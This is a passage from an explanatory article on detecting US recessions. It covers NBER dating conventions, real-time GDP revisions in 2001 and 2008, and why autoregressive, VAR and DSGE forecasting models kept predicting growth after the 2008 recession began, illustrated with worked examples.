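# Detecting the start of a recession: why linear and structural forecasting models were late in 2008, and which models were earlier

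## Recessions, turning points and what a forecaster can know at the time

A recession is a period in which output, employment and income fall across most of an economy. Economies are usually expanding, and most recessions are short. Central banks, finance ministries and private firms forecast growth with statistical models fitted to past data, and these models tend to do worst when a recession begins. The best documented case is the US recession that followed the business-cycle peak of December 2007. It lasted 18 months, and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services the country produces, fell further than in any earlier contraction since quarterly records began in 1947. Many models kept predicting growth well after the recession had started, partly because of how the models work and partly because of the data forecasters had in 2008.

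### How a recession gets its dates

The US government publishes no official recession dates, so economists use those of the Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit research organisation. The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* lists the three criteria as depth, diffusion and duration. The committee allows an extreme reading on one to partly make up for a weak reading on another, so the slump of early 2020 counted as a recession even though it lasted only two months from peak to trough.

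For the monthly dates, the committee looks mainly at six series: real personal income less government transfers, payroll employment, employment as measured by the household survey, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. It gives them no fixed weights, although in recent decades it has relied most on income and payrolls. For the quarterly dates, it also uses GDP and gross domestic income (GDI), which is the total income earned in producing the same output. GDP and GDI should be equal, but in practice they differ because of measurement error.

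Newspapers often use a simpler rule, which defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. The NBER's dating committee rejects this rule because GDP is only one measure of activity, two tiny declines would be enough to satisfy it, and it cannot identify the month when a recession begins. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* gives 2001 as an example of a recession without two consecutive quarters of decline.

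Economic activity is highest in the peak month and lowest in the trough month, and economists call both turning points. The NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee counts the peak month as the last month of the expansion, so the onset of a recession, its first month, is the month after the peak. In its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008*, the committee placed the peak in December 2007 (2007Q4) and described it as both the end of the expansion and the beginning of a recession. Its counting rule, however, puts the onset in January 2008 (2008Q1). Writers give either month as the start of the recession, depending on whether they mean the peak or the onset.

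The same one-month difference affects measures of the committee's delay. Pascal Michaillat (2026), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, counts from the onset and finds an average delay of 6.3 months over the six recessions since the committee's creation in 1978, and 11 months for the recession that began in January 2008. The NBER counts from the peak, which adds a month to each figure.

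| Peak | Onset | Announcement | Months from peak | Months from onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | 4 |
| July 1981 | August 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | 5 |
| July 1990 | August 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | 8 |
| March 2001 | April 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | 7 |
| December 2007 | January 2008 | December 2008 | 12 | 11 |
| February 2020 | March 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | 3 |

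The committee announced the start of the 1990–91 and 2020 recessions after they had ended, and the start of the 2001 recession in the month of its trough.

The committee deliberately waits before naming a peak, for reasons it gave in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008). It wants to be confident that activity has already fallen far enough to count as a recession, even if activity started rising again at once. It also wants to avoid changing its dates later, and since 1978 it has never changed one. The memo dates from the first month of the recession and still gives March 2001 as the latest peak. Frankel (2008), a member of the committee, wrote in *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession* that its job is to be definitive rather than fast, and that "we deliberately get there last."

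The committee's dates are a good standard for when a recession began, but detecting a recession before the committee announces it is an easy test. The Congressional Research Service told members of Congress in *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) that there is often little doubt about a recession well before the announcement, and that policymakers who wait for it may find the recession already over. Economists have built many rules to identify recessions sooner.

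### Three tasks, and what "late" means for each

Forecasting a recession means giving warning before it starts. For the recession of 2008, a model had to give a public warning by December 2007, and later signals do not count. The econometrician James Hamilton doubts that anyone can do this reliably. In *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, Hamilton (2010) argues that if people had foreseen the recession, firms would not have been stuck with workers and stock they did not need, the Federal Reserve would probably have eased policy sooner, and the recession probably would not have happened. His argument is weaker against a warning that few people believe.

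Detecting a recession means recognising, from data on recent months, that the economy has already passed its peak. Lateness is the number of months from January 2008 to the day the signal became public. The committee's announcement on 1 December 2008 is a natural outer limit, since a later signal gives the public no new information about whether a recession has begun.

A model that fails to forecast a recession can still detect one after it starts. In 1988 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson began sending out monthly recession probabilities from an index model. Their probabilities for three and six months ahead stayed below 50% throughout the recession of 1990–91, but their probability for the current month signaled a recession by November 1990, three months after the onset. Hamilton concludes that their record would have looked pretty good if they had emphasized recognizing recessions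 over predicting them.

Forecasting growth during a recession means predicting how much the economy will shrink or grow. Even when everyone agrees that the economy is shrinking, a model may predict a return to normal growth next quarter, and do so again the quarter after. Such a model is late in the sense that its growth forecasts fall more slowly than actual growth. The natural measure of this lateness is the forecast error in percentage points of growth, which a count of months would not capture.

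### What the GDP figures looked like at the time

Forecasters work with figures that are published late and then revised. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles GDP, described its timetable in *Gross Domestic Product Fourth Quarter 2001 "advance" estimate* (2002). It publishes the first estimate, called "advance", near the end of the month after the quarter closes, and two more at monthly intervals. Each summer it revises roughly the last three years of figures, and about every five years it revises the accounts more thoroughly, including their definitions. A vintage is the set of figures as they stood on a given date, and real-time data are the vintages that a forecaster could have used at the time.

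The 2001 recession shows how much the choice of data vintage can matter. Growth rates are annualized, meaning they give the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year.

| Real GDP growth, % | 2001Q1 | 2001Q2 | 2001Q3 | 2001Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published 30 January 2002 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| As published 20 December 2002 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

In January 2002, with the recession already over, the GDP figures for 2001 showed one quarter of decline between quarters of weak growth. The BEA's *Gross Domestic Product Third Quarter 2002 "final" estimates* (2002) instead showed three successive declines in 2001, followed by a brisk recovery. Most of the change came with the 2002 annual revision, and the agency's *Summary of the Revisions to the National Income and Product Accounts* lists the longer downturn as its first result. The revision cut growth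 in each of the first two quarters by 1.9 percentage points, just outside the range of −1.8 to +3.0 points that contained nine-tenths of the agency's earlier revisions from the third estimate to the latest one.

Hamilton uses this case to show how much harder it is to see a recession in the data available at the time, and he is right about January 2002. But later revisions, though based on fuller data, can also make a recession less clear, as happened after December 2002. The BEA's *National Income and Product Accounts* (2009), which reported a comprehensive revision, shows GDP rising at an annual rate of 0.1% between 2000Q4 and 2001Q3. Under the two-quarter rule, the January 2002 figures would have shown no recession and the December 2002 figures a clear one. The NBER now lists 2001 among the recessions that do not meet the rule.

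Because GDP figures are published with a delay, the latest one available until 30 October 2008 was for April to June, and it showed growth of 2.8%. That day the BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2008 (advance)* (2008) reported a 0.3% decline in the third quarter. History News Network's *Latest GDP Revisions* lists the growth rates forecasters had at the time for the year since the peak quarter beside the revised rates of July 2009. In the first row below, the third-quarter figure comes from the October release.

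| Real GDP growth, % | 2007Q4 | 2008Q1 | 2008Q2 | 2008Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As known 30 October 2008 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | −0.3 |
| After the revision of July 2009 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 1.5 | −2.7 |

Over the first three quarters of 2008, the October figures show average growth of about 1.1%, while the revised figures show an average decline of about 0.6%. The revision also changed the last quarter of 2007 from a small fall to respectable growth, which makes the peak much easier to see. Someone with only the October figures could reasonably have taken 2008 for a slow year with a good spring. One warning in the spring figures was that purchases by US residents, including imports, had slipped by 0.1%, even though exports had jumped and imports had dropped.

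The two-quarter rule would have identified the recession later than the committee did. By December, the estimated third-quarter decline was 0.5%, but the first fourth-quarter estimate, a fall of 3.8%, came out on 30 January 2009. The data did not show two consecutive negative quarters until then, thirteen months after the peak. According to the BEA (2011), the estimated fourth-quarter fall was revised to 6.2% within a month and was 8.9% after the July 2011 revision. The agency explains that early estimates are harder to make in recessions because some firms close and others return incomplete surveys or none. For some components, the advance estimate also relies on two months of data and an assumption about the third.

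In its October 2008 release, the BEA said the average revision from the advance to the latest estimate was 1.2 percentage points and that its quarterly estimates correctly showed the direction of change 98% of the time. GDP rises in most quarters, so that rate is weak evidence that the estimates are reliable near a turning point. Revisions changed the sign of estimated growth in four of the eight quarters in the two tables above.

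GDP was the most ambiguous evidence available in 2008. Payroll employment had fallen every month since December 2007. GDI had peaked in 2007Q3, and income less transfers in December 2007. In its December 2008 announcement, the NBER committee wrote that everything except the product-side measure of output confirmed a recession. However, the indicators peaked at different times, with industrial production peaking in January 2008 and manufacturing and trade sales in June. Frankel thought the output measures showed a rough plateau from the autumn of 2007 to the summer of 2008. A forecaster who followed jobs and incomes had better grounds for alarm than one who followed GDP alone, but before the autumn of 2008 it was still a matter of judgement whether the economy was in recession.

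### Judging a model's record

Data revisions complicate any claim that a model would have detected the recession. The weakest support for such a claim is a good fit to the data used to build the model. In a pseudo-out-of-sample test, the researcher picks a past date, estimates the model only on earlier observations, and checks it against what came next. If the data are today's revised figures, the test still uses information that nobody had then. A pseudo-real-time test avoids this by using data vintages, the figures as published at the time. When Marcelle Chauvet and Hamilton tested a GDP-based recession indicator this way in 2006, its reliability dropped considerably, and they recommended waiting an extra quarter before making any call.

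Even when a test uses the right data vintages, the researcher knows how history turned out and may have chosen the model accordingly. Michaillat acknowledges this about his own tests, because he had seen the full history before he began. Only a forecast published at the time avoids this problem. Stock and Watson's index had tracked past recessions very well before they started to publish it, but it gave no advance warning of the first recession after that. A few such public records exist for 2008, including Hamilton's recession index, which he posted every quarter on the website Econbrowser from July 2005.

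The usual score for growth forecasts is the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 1 and 7 points produce an RMSFE of 5, while their plain average is 4. The score also depends on which vintage of the data is used as the outcome. A forecast of zero growth for 2008Q4 was wrong by 3.8 points against the first estimate and by 8.9 points against the July 2011 figure.

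Many models designed to perform better at turning points use regimes, which are states of the economy in which growth has its own average and dynamics. Hamilton calculated that from 1947 to 2004, US growth averaged 4.5% in the quarters that the NBER assigns to expansions and −1.2% in those it assigns to recessions. A model with a single average for all quarters puts it at about 3.4%, much closer to the expansion average than to the recession average.

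## Why linear autoregressions forecast too much growth in a recession

A linear autoregression (AR) forecasts GDP growth using only past GDP growth, and economists often use it as the benchmark for more elaborate models. It is hard to beat in ordinary years, but in a recession it predicts too much growth, usually for several quarters in a row, because every forecast moves back towards an average growth rate calculated mostly from expansions.

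### How an autoregression makes its forecasts

An AR with one lag, or AR(1), is the equation

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here yₜ is growth in quarter t, c is a constant, φ is a fixed coefficient, and eₜ is a shock that averages zero and that past growth does not help to predict. The forecaster estimates c and φ by least squares, which means choosing the values that make the sum of squared errors over past quarters as small as possible. If φ lies between −1 and 1, growth varies around a long-run mean μ = c/(1 − φ). In terms of gaps from that mean, the same equation is

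yₜ − μ = φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ

To forecast the next quarter, the forecaster sets the unknown shock to zero, which leaves μ + φ(yₜ − μ). For the quarter after that, the forecaster feeds this forecast back into the equation in place of actual growth. Repeating the step gives the forecast h quarters ahead:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = μ + φʰ(yₜ − μ)

Every forecast is therefore the mean plus a fraction of the gap between current growth and the mean, and the fraction shrinks with each quarter ahead. If φ is 0.22, a reasonable value for US growth, 22% of the gap remains after one quarter, 5% after two and 1% after three. Economists call this mean reversion. It matches the finding in *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity* (Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2025) that AR forecasts of US GDP were uninformative beyond three quarters.

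An AR(2) adds a second lag:

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + eₜ

The mean of an AR(2) is c/(1 − φ₁ − φ₂). If dₕ is the gap between the mean and the forecast for h quarters ahead, then dₕ = φ₁dₕ₋₁ + φ₂dₕ₋₂, where d₀ and d₋₁ are the gaps between the mean and actual growth in the two latest quarters. The forecast can return to the mean more slowly than in an AR(1), and its path need not be smooth, but in any stable model it converges to the mean.

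The least squares estimate of μ is very close to average growth in the sample, and expansions made up about 80% of the quarters in Hamilton's data for 1947 to 2004.

### A worked example with two regimes

We can calculate how large the resulting error should be from Hamilton's figures. Suppose growth in each quarter equals the current regime's average, 4.5% in expansions and −1.2% in recessions, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. Suppose also that an expansion continues into the next quarter with probability 0.95 and a recession with probability 0.78.

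An expansion then has a 5% chance of ending each quarter and a recession has a 22% chance, so in the long run the economy spends 5/(5 + 22), or 18.5%, of quarters in recession. Mean growth is 0.815 × 4.5 + 0.185 × (−1.2), or about 3.4%.

The best AR(1) coefficient is the correlation between growth in one quarter and growth in the next. Movement between the regimes, whose averages are 5.7 points apart, contributes a variance of 5.7² × 0.185 × 0.815 = 4.90. The noise contributes 3.4² = 11.56. Only the regime carries over from quarter to quarter, with a correlation of 0.95 + 0.78 − 1 = 0.73. The coefficient is therefore

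φ = 0.73 × 4.90/(4.90 + 11.56) = 0.22

Regimes are persistent, but they account for only 30% of the variance of growth. A linear autoregression applies the same coefficient to every departure from the mean, and most departures are noise that will be gone next quarter. The coefficient that works best on average is therefore small, and it is much too small when a recession causes the departure.

The first published figure for the last quarter of 2008 was a fall of 3.8%, or 3.9% as a logarithmic change, which is the figure Hamilton gives. The AR(1) forecast for the next quarter is 3.44 + 0.217 × (−3.9 − 3.44), or growth of 1.8%. A forecaster who knew that the economy was in the recession regime would forecast growth of about zero (0.78 × (−1.2) + 0.22 × 4.5). The best AR(2) in this example has coefficients of 0.19 and 0.12, and its forecast in the table also uses the fall of 0.5% then estimated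 for the third quarter.

| Forecast growth, % | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| AR(2) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Recession regime known | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

All three forecasts return to the same mean because recessions end, but they do so at different speeds. Over the year, the AR(1) forecast averages 2.9%, and the forecast made with the regime known averages 1.2%. Longer lags help only a little. Even with unlimited lags, the coefficients of the best linear forecast add up to about 0.40, so after an endless run of typical recession quarters at −1.2%, it would still predict growth of 1.6%.

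The start of a recession looks quite different. In the next table, growth in the previous quarter is set to the average for its regime.

| Growth, % | AR(1) forecast | Forecast with current regime known | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of a recession | 3.7 | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| Each later quarter of the recession | 2.4 | 0.1 | −1.2 |

In the first quarter of the recession, both forecasts are about five points too high. The forecaster who knows the regime does slightly worse, because knowing that the economy is in an expansion is a reason to expect strong growth, and during an expansion the chance of a recession next quarter is always 5%. In later quarters, knowing the regime cuts the average error from 3.6 points to 1.3.

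Linearity therefore helps explain why an AR is slow to respond after a recession starts, but not why it fails to foresee the start. Even after the start, part of the gap between the AR(1) forecast and the forecast with the regime known comes from information no forecaster has, because nobody observes the regime directly. A forecaster who saw only the −3.9% quarter and weighed the two regimes would put the probability of recession at 78% and forecast growth of 1.0%, about halfway between the two. After a single quarter of −1.2%, the same method forecasts 2.2%, hardly below the AR(1)'s 2.4%. Its advantage grows with more evidence. With the third-quarter fall included as well, it forecasts 0.5%, against 1.6% from the AR(2).

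Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005) simulated data from many regime-switching models, so growth in the data really did switch between regimes. The switching models fit past data better than linear models but forecast only slightly better, mainly because they misclassified future regimes. A model can therefore describe recessions well without being able to predict when the next one will begin.

### Forecast failure as a shift in the mean

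In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) argue more generally that the main cause of systematic forecast failure is a location shift, a sudden change in the mean around which a series varies.

An AR(1) shows the mechanism. Suppose the mean changes from μ to μ*, φ stays the same, and the forecaster goes on using μ. Actual growth next quarter is μ* + φ(yₜ − μ*) + eₜ₊₁, while the forecast is μ + φ(yₜ − μ). The forecast error is the difference between them:

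yₜ₊₁ − ŷₜ₊₁ = (1 − φ)(μ* − μ) + eₜ₊₁

The first term on the right is the same however long ago the shift took place. The error does not depend on the latest growth rate, yₜ, so new data do not shrink it unless the forecaster re-estimates or adjusts the model. This produces a run of errors with the same sign. If the mean falls from 3.4% to −1.2% and φ is 0.22, the error averages −3.6 points each quarter, as in the later quarters of the recession described above.

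Clements and Hendry derive the corresponding result for systems of many variables and compare location shifts with other sources of forecast error. A forecaster may omit a relevant variable, choose the wrong number of lags, estimate the coefficients imprecisely or use inaccurate data, and the coefficients on past values may change. Many of these faults make forecasts less precise without consistently biasing them. For example, if a series varies around zero, a change in φ leaves the average forecast error at zero. A shift in the mean, however, biases every forecast until someone corrects for it.

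A model can therefore describe the past exactly and still forecast badly, because the error comes from a change that the past data do not contain. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry attribute this problem to all equilibrium-correction models, meaning models whose forecasts return to a fixed long-run level or growth path. They include almost all time-series regressions in this class, along with vector autoregressions and DSGE models.

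Castle and Hendry illustrate the pattern by plotting successive eight-quarter forecasts of US GDP against the actual figures. At the start of the 2008 recession, each forecast rises while actual GDP falls, and the errors continue until near the trough. They call such charts "hedgehog" graphs because the forecasts stick out like spines. They note that these forecasts tend to rise when outcomes fall, because the model predicts a bigger rebound the further growth drops below its old mean.

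It is debatable whether a recession is a location shift. In the two-regime example, the overall mean never changes, and recessions recur as part of a stable process. Clements and Hendry usually treat the shift as something the forecaster neither anticipates nor models. Both descriptions imply the same run of errors while the recession lasts, but they suggest different remedies. If the lower mean is permanent, the forecaster should drop the old one as fast as possible. But if a recession lasts 1/0.22, or about four and a half quarters, on average, a forecaster who has just adapted to it may soon forecast too little growth.

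### Repairs and what they cost

Forecasters have long adjusted models by hand when the forecasts go off track. An intercept correction does this systematically by adding a recent forecast error to the next forecast. If an AR(1) was 4 points too high last quarter, the forecaster takes 4 points off this quarter's forecast. With the whole of the latest error added, the forecast becomes

ŷₜ₊₁ = yₜ + φ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

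The corrected formula no longer contains the mean μ, so the forecast does not return to it. After growth of −0.5% and then −3.9%, the AR(1) forecasts −4.6% with the correction and 1.8% without it.

Differencing has the same effect. The forecaster estimates the model as usual, then uses it to forecast the change in growth, which removes the constant. A cruder version ignores the estimated model and predicts that growth next quarter will equal growth this quarter. Clements and Hendry show why this rule can work well after a shift. The latest growth figure already reflects the new mean and the effects of any variables the model leaves out, so the forecaster doesn't have to identify them.

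The naive rule also makes forecasts noisier, because the latest figure contains last quarter's shock, which the rule projects into the next quarter. Clements and Hendry find that this doubles the shocks' contribution to the forecast-error variance. An earlier paper by Clements and Hendry (1996) similarly concluded that intercept corrections may reduce bias only if the error variance increases.

In the two-regime example, the no-change rule has no bias while a recession continues, but its RMSFE is 4.8 points, only slightly better than the AR(1)'s 5.0. Over all quarters, its RMSFE is 5.1, against 4.0 for the AR(1). On these figures, the small gain in recessions comes with a large loss of accuracy in expansions.

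The comparison is probably too harsh for 2008, because the noise of 3.4 points reflects the whole period since 1947, and growth had become much steadier since the 1980s. With less noise, a large fall is better evidence of a real change. Castle and Hendry show that a device of this kind forecast UK GDP one quarter ahead in 2008–2012 with a much smaller bias and mean squared error than a conventional model.

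Averaging growth over the last four quarters, instead of using only the latest, reduces the noise in a forecast but makes it adapt more slowly to a shift. Neither method helps when the shift comes after the forecast is made, so both forecast too much growth at the start of a recession, as other methods do.

Another remedy is to estimate the model on recent data only, usually a rolling window of fixed length. This makes sense if the economy has changed, but having fewer observations makes the coefficients less precise. The window can also contain too few recession quarters. A 60-quarter window ending in 2007Q4 contains only three, all from 2001. With Hamilton's averages, mean growth in such a window would be 4.2%, higher than the 3.4% for the full sample. Once the recession starts, each recession quarter that replaces an expansion quarter lowers the mean by only about 0.1 percentage point.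 Discounted least squares, which keeps all the data but gives older quarters less weight, adapts just as gradually unless the discount is steep.

Models with time-varying coefficients let the constant, and sometimes the other coefficients, drift a little each quarter. The forecaster has to decide in advance how much drift to allow. The model cannot follow an abrupt fall in growth if the coefficients drift too little, but allowing too much drift makes them respond to noise.

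Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities*, tested all these repairs on real-time US data from 1970 to 2005. They applied 86 methods to small models of output, inflation and a short-term interest rate, and compared the forecasts with those of simple one-variable models, including an AR(2) for GDP growth. Their main tables report results for 27 methods in 48 comparisons, which cover output and inflation, two periods and horizons of up to a year.

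About two-thirds of the methods did worse on average than the simple benchmark. Intercept corrections and discounted least squares were among the worst, with RMSFEs about 15% above the benchmark's. Estimating models on rolling windows was less accurate on average than using the full sample in every case. Methods that worked in one period often failed in the next. One that searched for past breaks in the constant forecast output well in 1970–84, but its one-year-ahead output forecasts for 1985–2005 had an RMSFE 60% above the benchmark's. For GDP growth in that later period, only models with time-varying coefficients beat the AR(2), and only at the one-year horizon. Averaging the forecasts of different models was the most reliable method overall, and the best average had an RMSFE about 6% below the benchmark's.

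These results are a good measure of how much the repairs reduce forecast accuracy in ordinary times. They are weaker evidence of how much the repairs help in a deep recession, since the data stop before 2008 and the later period contains only two mild recessions. Clark and McCracken also combine output with inflation, and they acknowledge that intercept corrections and discounting might do better in other versions. Still, a forecaster choosing a method in 2006 would have had little reason to pick the repairs most likely to help in 2008.

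### Why more variables do not remove the problem

An AR ignores employment, interest rates, share prices and everything else that might give warning of a recession. The natural extension is a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts several series at once from the past values of all of them. With one lag, it is

xₜ = c + Axₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where xₜ is now a list of variables and A is a table of fixed coefficients. The forecast h quarters ahead is

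x̂ₜ₊ₕ = μ + Aʰ(xₜ − μ)

This is the AR(1) formula with A in place of φ. In a stable VAR, Aʰ shrinks towards zero as h increases, so the forecasts return to means estimated mostly from expansions. Clark and McCracken note that beyond a year the forecasts depend increasingly on these means. If mean growth shifts, a VAR makes the same kind of repeated error as an AR.

Extra variables can still improve the forecast of the next few quarters. If one of them changes before output does, a VAR can predict a slowdown while GDP is still growing well. But because the VAR's coefficients are fixed, a one-point change in that variable has the same effect on the forecast whether the economy is in the middle of an expansion or close to a peak. The least-squares estimate of that effect is again a compromise, usually too weak in recessions and too strong the rest of the time.

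Adding variables also adds coefficients to estimate. A VAR with three variables and four lags has 13 coefficients in each equation, compared with three in an AR(2). Bayesian VARs (BVARs) limit the resulting noise in the estimates by pulling the coefficients towards values chosen in advance. In Clark and McCracken's comparisons, this reduced the average RMSFE from 3% to 1% above the benchmark. However, BVARs still have a fixed mean.

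### Adding a recession probability to an autoregression

Kotchoni and Stevanovic keep the AR(1) but give it information about the regime that may prevail in the quarter they are forecasting. They first estimate a probit, a regression that turns its inputs into a probability between zero and one. The only input in their main version is the term spread, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds minus the yield on three-month bills. The output is P, the probability that the economy will be in recession h quarters from now. They then estimate

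yₜ₊ₕ = a + byₜ + δP + error

with a separate regression for each horizon. The coefficient δ should be negative, so a higher recession probability lowers the growth forecast. When P is close to zero, the model is practically an ordinary AR. As P rises, the forecast moves towards recession growth, even if the latest GDP figure was strong.

The data run from 1959 to 2016, and the test forecasts begin in 1981. Kotchoni and Stevanovic used GDP data as published at the time of each forecast and re-estimated the models only when the NBER announced a turning point, so the probit relied only on recession dates already announced. The table gives their results for forecasts four quarters ahead, measured against final GDP figures. A ratio below 1 means the model with the recession probability had the smaller mean squared error.

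| Compared with | All quarters | Recession quarters |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| AR(1) with the term spread added linearly | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Markov-switching model with a changing constant | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The mean squared error was 13% lower than the AR(1)'s overall and 27% lower in recessions, or about 7% and 15% lower in RMSFE. The recession result is based on only 16 quarters, and Kotchoni and Stevanovic warn against taking its statistical significance too seriously. The gain also depends on which GDP figures the forecasts are compared with. Against the first published figures, the plain AR(1) was more accurate over the full period at every horizon.

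In recessions, a linear model with the term spread (second row of the table) did almost as well as the model with the recession probability. Its squared error was also about 26% below that of the AR(1), so most of the gain in recessions came from the new information in the spread and very little from the nonlinear probit. The probit mattered outside recessions. Over all quarters, the linear model was only about 1% better than the AR(1), because it let the spread move the forecast even when a recession was very unlikely. A fixed-coefficient model with the right leading variable can therefore reduce its errors in recessions, but it loses most of that benefit in expansions.

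In recessions, even the best model had 72% of the AR(1)'s bias, but the variance of its errors was 30% higher. The Markov-switching models did better than the augmented AR during recessions except at three and four quarters ahead, where the term spread predicts best.

For the 2008 recession, Kotchoni and Stevanovic compared forecasts made from late 2006 onwards. The AR forecasts were roughly flat at every horizon, as the formula implies. The forecasts that included the recession probability followed actual growth more closely but were still much too high. Their averages for three and four quarters ahead rose during the recession, probably because falling short-term interest rates widened the term spread and so lowered the estimated recession probability. The Markov-switching model's forecasts did not drop until 2009Q1.

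The method also gives a pessimistic forecast, which assumes that the target quarter will be in recession, and an optimistic one, which assumes that it won't. Both are adjusted for how surprising the assumed outcome would be. When the spread gives little warning of a recession, the pessimistic forecast is lower, because a recession that came anyway would probably reflect a bad shock. Actual growth in 2008Q4 and 2009Q1 was closer to the pessimistic forecasts than to the average ones. But the pessimistic forecasts only show how bad a recession could be, so a forecaster would still have needed a reason to expect one.

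Almost all of this evidence comes from tests run after the event. An earlier version of the work, *Forecasting U.S. Recessions and Economic Activity* (Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2016), did predict in advance that there would be no recession until at least 2018Q1. The next peak came in February 2020, so the forecast was right, though a simple AR would also have predicted continued growth.

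## Why structural (DSGE) models predicted a return to growth

A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model describes the decisions of households, firms and a central bank, and treats business cycles as the result of random shocks to an economy that would otherwise grow steadily. Central banks use these models to compare policies and to forecast. Although economic theory determines much of their structure, DSGE models made much the same forecasting errors in the recession of 2007–09 as a linear autoregression. A DSGE model can predict faster growth than usual straight after a collapse, because in the model the economy recovers the output it lost.

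### From three equations to a forecast

Wieland and Wolters (2010), in *The Diversity of Forecasts from Macroeconomic Models of the U.S. Economy*, explain the method using a small New Keynesian model, in which firms cannot adjust their prices freely, so interest rates affect output. With slightly simplified notation, its equations are

xₜ = Eₜxₜ₊₁ − (1/τ)(Rₜ − Eₜπₜ₊₁) + (1 − ρ)gₜ + (θ/τ)zₜ

πₜ = βEₜπₜ₊₁ + κ(xₜ − gₜ)

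Rₜ = λRₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)(ψ₁πₜ + ψ₂xₜ) + εₜ

Here x is output, π is inflation and R is the central bank's interest rate. Each is a deviation from the steady state, the path the economy would follow without shocks. Eₜ marks an expectation formed in quarter t, and the Greek letters other than π and ε are fixed parameters.

The top equation describes demand. Households spend more today if they expect higher output tomorrow, and less if the interest rate is high relative to expected inflation. In the middle equation, firms raise prices faster when they expect inflation or when output is high. The last equation is the central bank's rule for adjusting the interest rate gradually in response to inflation and output. The shocks are government spending g, technology z and a surprise in interest-rate policy, ε. Government spending and technology each follow an AR(1), so gₜ equals ρgₜ₋₁ plus a new random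 disturbance, and zₜ equals θzₜ₋₁ plus a separate disturbance.

These equations approximate the curved relationships that result from the decisions of households and firms. The modeller linearises the model, replacing the curves with straight lines that fit well near the steady state. A shock twice as large therefore has exactly twice the effect and fades at the same speed.

The next step is to solve the model. Today's output depends on what people expect tomorrow's output to be, and the model assumes that people form this expectation using the model itself. The solution removes the expectations and gives today's variables in terms of last quarter's variables and new shocks:

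sₜ = Gsₜ₋₁ + Huₜ

The list sₜ contains output, inflation, the interest rate and the persistent shocks, and uₜ contains the new disturbances. G and H are tables of coefficients that depend on the parameters.

The model can be solved by hand when the only shock is to government spending and the central bank responds only to inflation. The solution is xₜ = gₜ, with inflation and the interest rate at their steady-state values. People expect output of ρgₜ next quarter, so the demand equation becomes xₜ = ρgₜ + (1 − ρ)gₜ = gₜ, and the other two equations also hold. Output therefore returns to trend at the same rate as the shock fades.

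The forecaster then has to estimate the parameters and the current state of the economy. Most of the models in the study use Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the parameters. A further equation links the model to published GDP:

growthₜ = γ + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + zₜ

where γ is trend growth. Nobody observes the shocks directly, so the forecaster infers them with the Kalman filter, a procedure that updates the estimated state each time new data arrive.

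To forecast, the modeller sets all future disturbances to zero and applies G repeatedly. The forecast of the state h quarters ahead is Gʰsₜ, which has the same form as the forecast from a VAR. In a stable model, this forecast shrinks towards zero as h increases, so predicted output returns to its trend and predicted growth returns to γ.

*How Useful are DSGE Macroeconomic Models for Forecasting?* (Wickens, 2012) shows that this similarity is general. A DSGE solution contains expected future values of variables that the theory does not explain, such as technology. If the forecaster predicts those variables from their own past, the model becomes a VAR whose coefficients must satisfy restrictions from the theory. It can forecast better than an ordinary VAR if the restrictions are right, but it still relies on past data and fixed coefficients.

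### Why the forecast can be a rebound

An autoregression for growth and a DSGE model can both predict a return to normal growth while disagreeing about the level of output. Suppose output is 4% below trend and the gap shrinks by a fifth each quarter, as in the example above with ρ = 0.8. The gap is 3.2% next quarter, so output has to grow 0.8 percentage points faster than trend that quarter, or about 3.2 points faster at an annual rate. With trend growth of 2.5% a year, the model forecasts annualized growth of about 5.7%, and it would forecast faster growth if the gap were larger.

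Larger models contain features that delay the recovery. *How Useful are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2011) describes two of them in the widely used Smets–Wouters model. Households have habits, judging their consumption against past consumption, so they change their spending gradually. Investment has adjustment costs, which make it expensive to raise or cut investment quickly. Spending that has begun to fall therefore tends to keep falling for a while, even as the original shock fades.

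For example, let the gap follow xₜ₊₁ = 1.3xₜ − 0.4xₜ₋₁, so that in the long run it also shrinks by a fifth each quarter. Suppose output was 2% below trend last quarter and is 4% below it now. The table compares the resulting forecasts with those of an AR(1) for growth with a coefficient of 0.22. Growth is per quarter and measured relative to trend.

| Growth relative to trend, percentage points | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters | Output gap after 4 quarters |
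|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap shrinks by a fifth each quarter | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −1.6% |
| Gap with inertia | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −3.0% |
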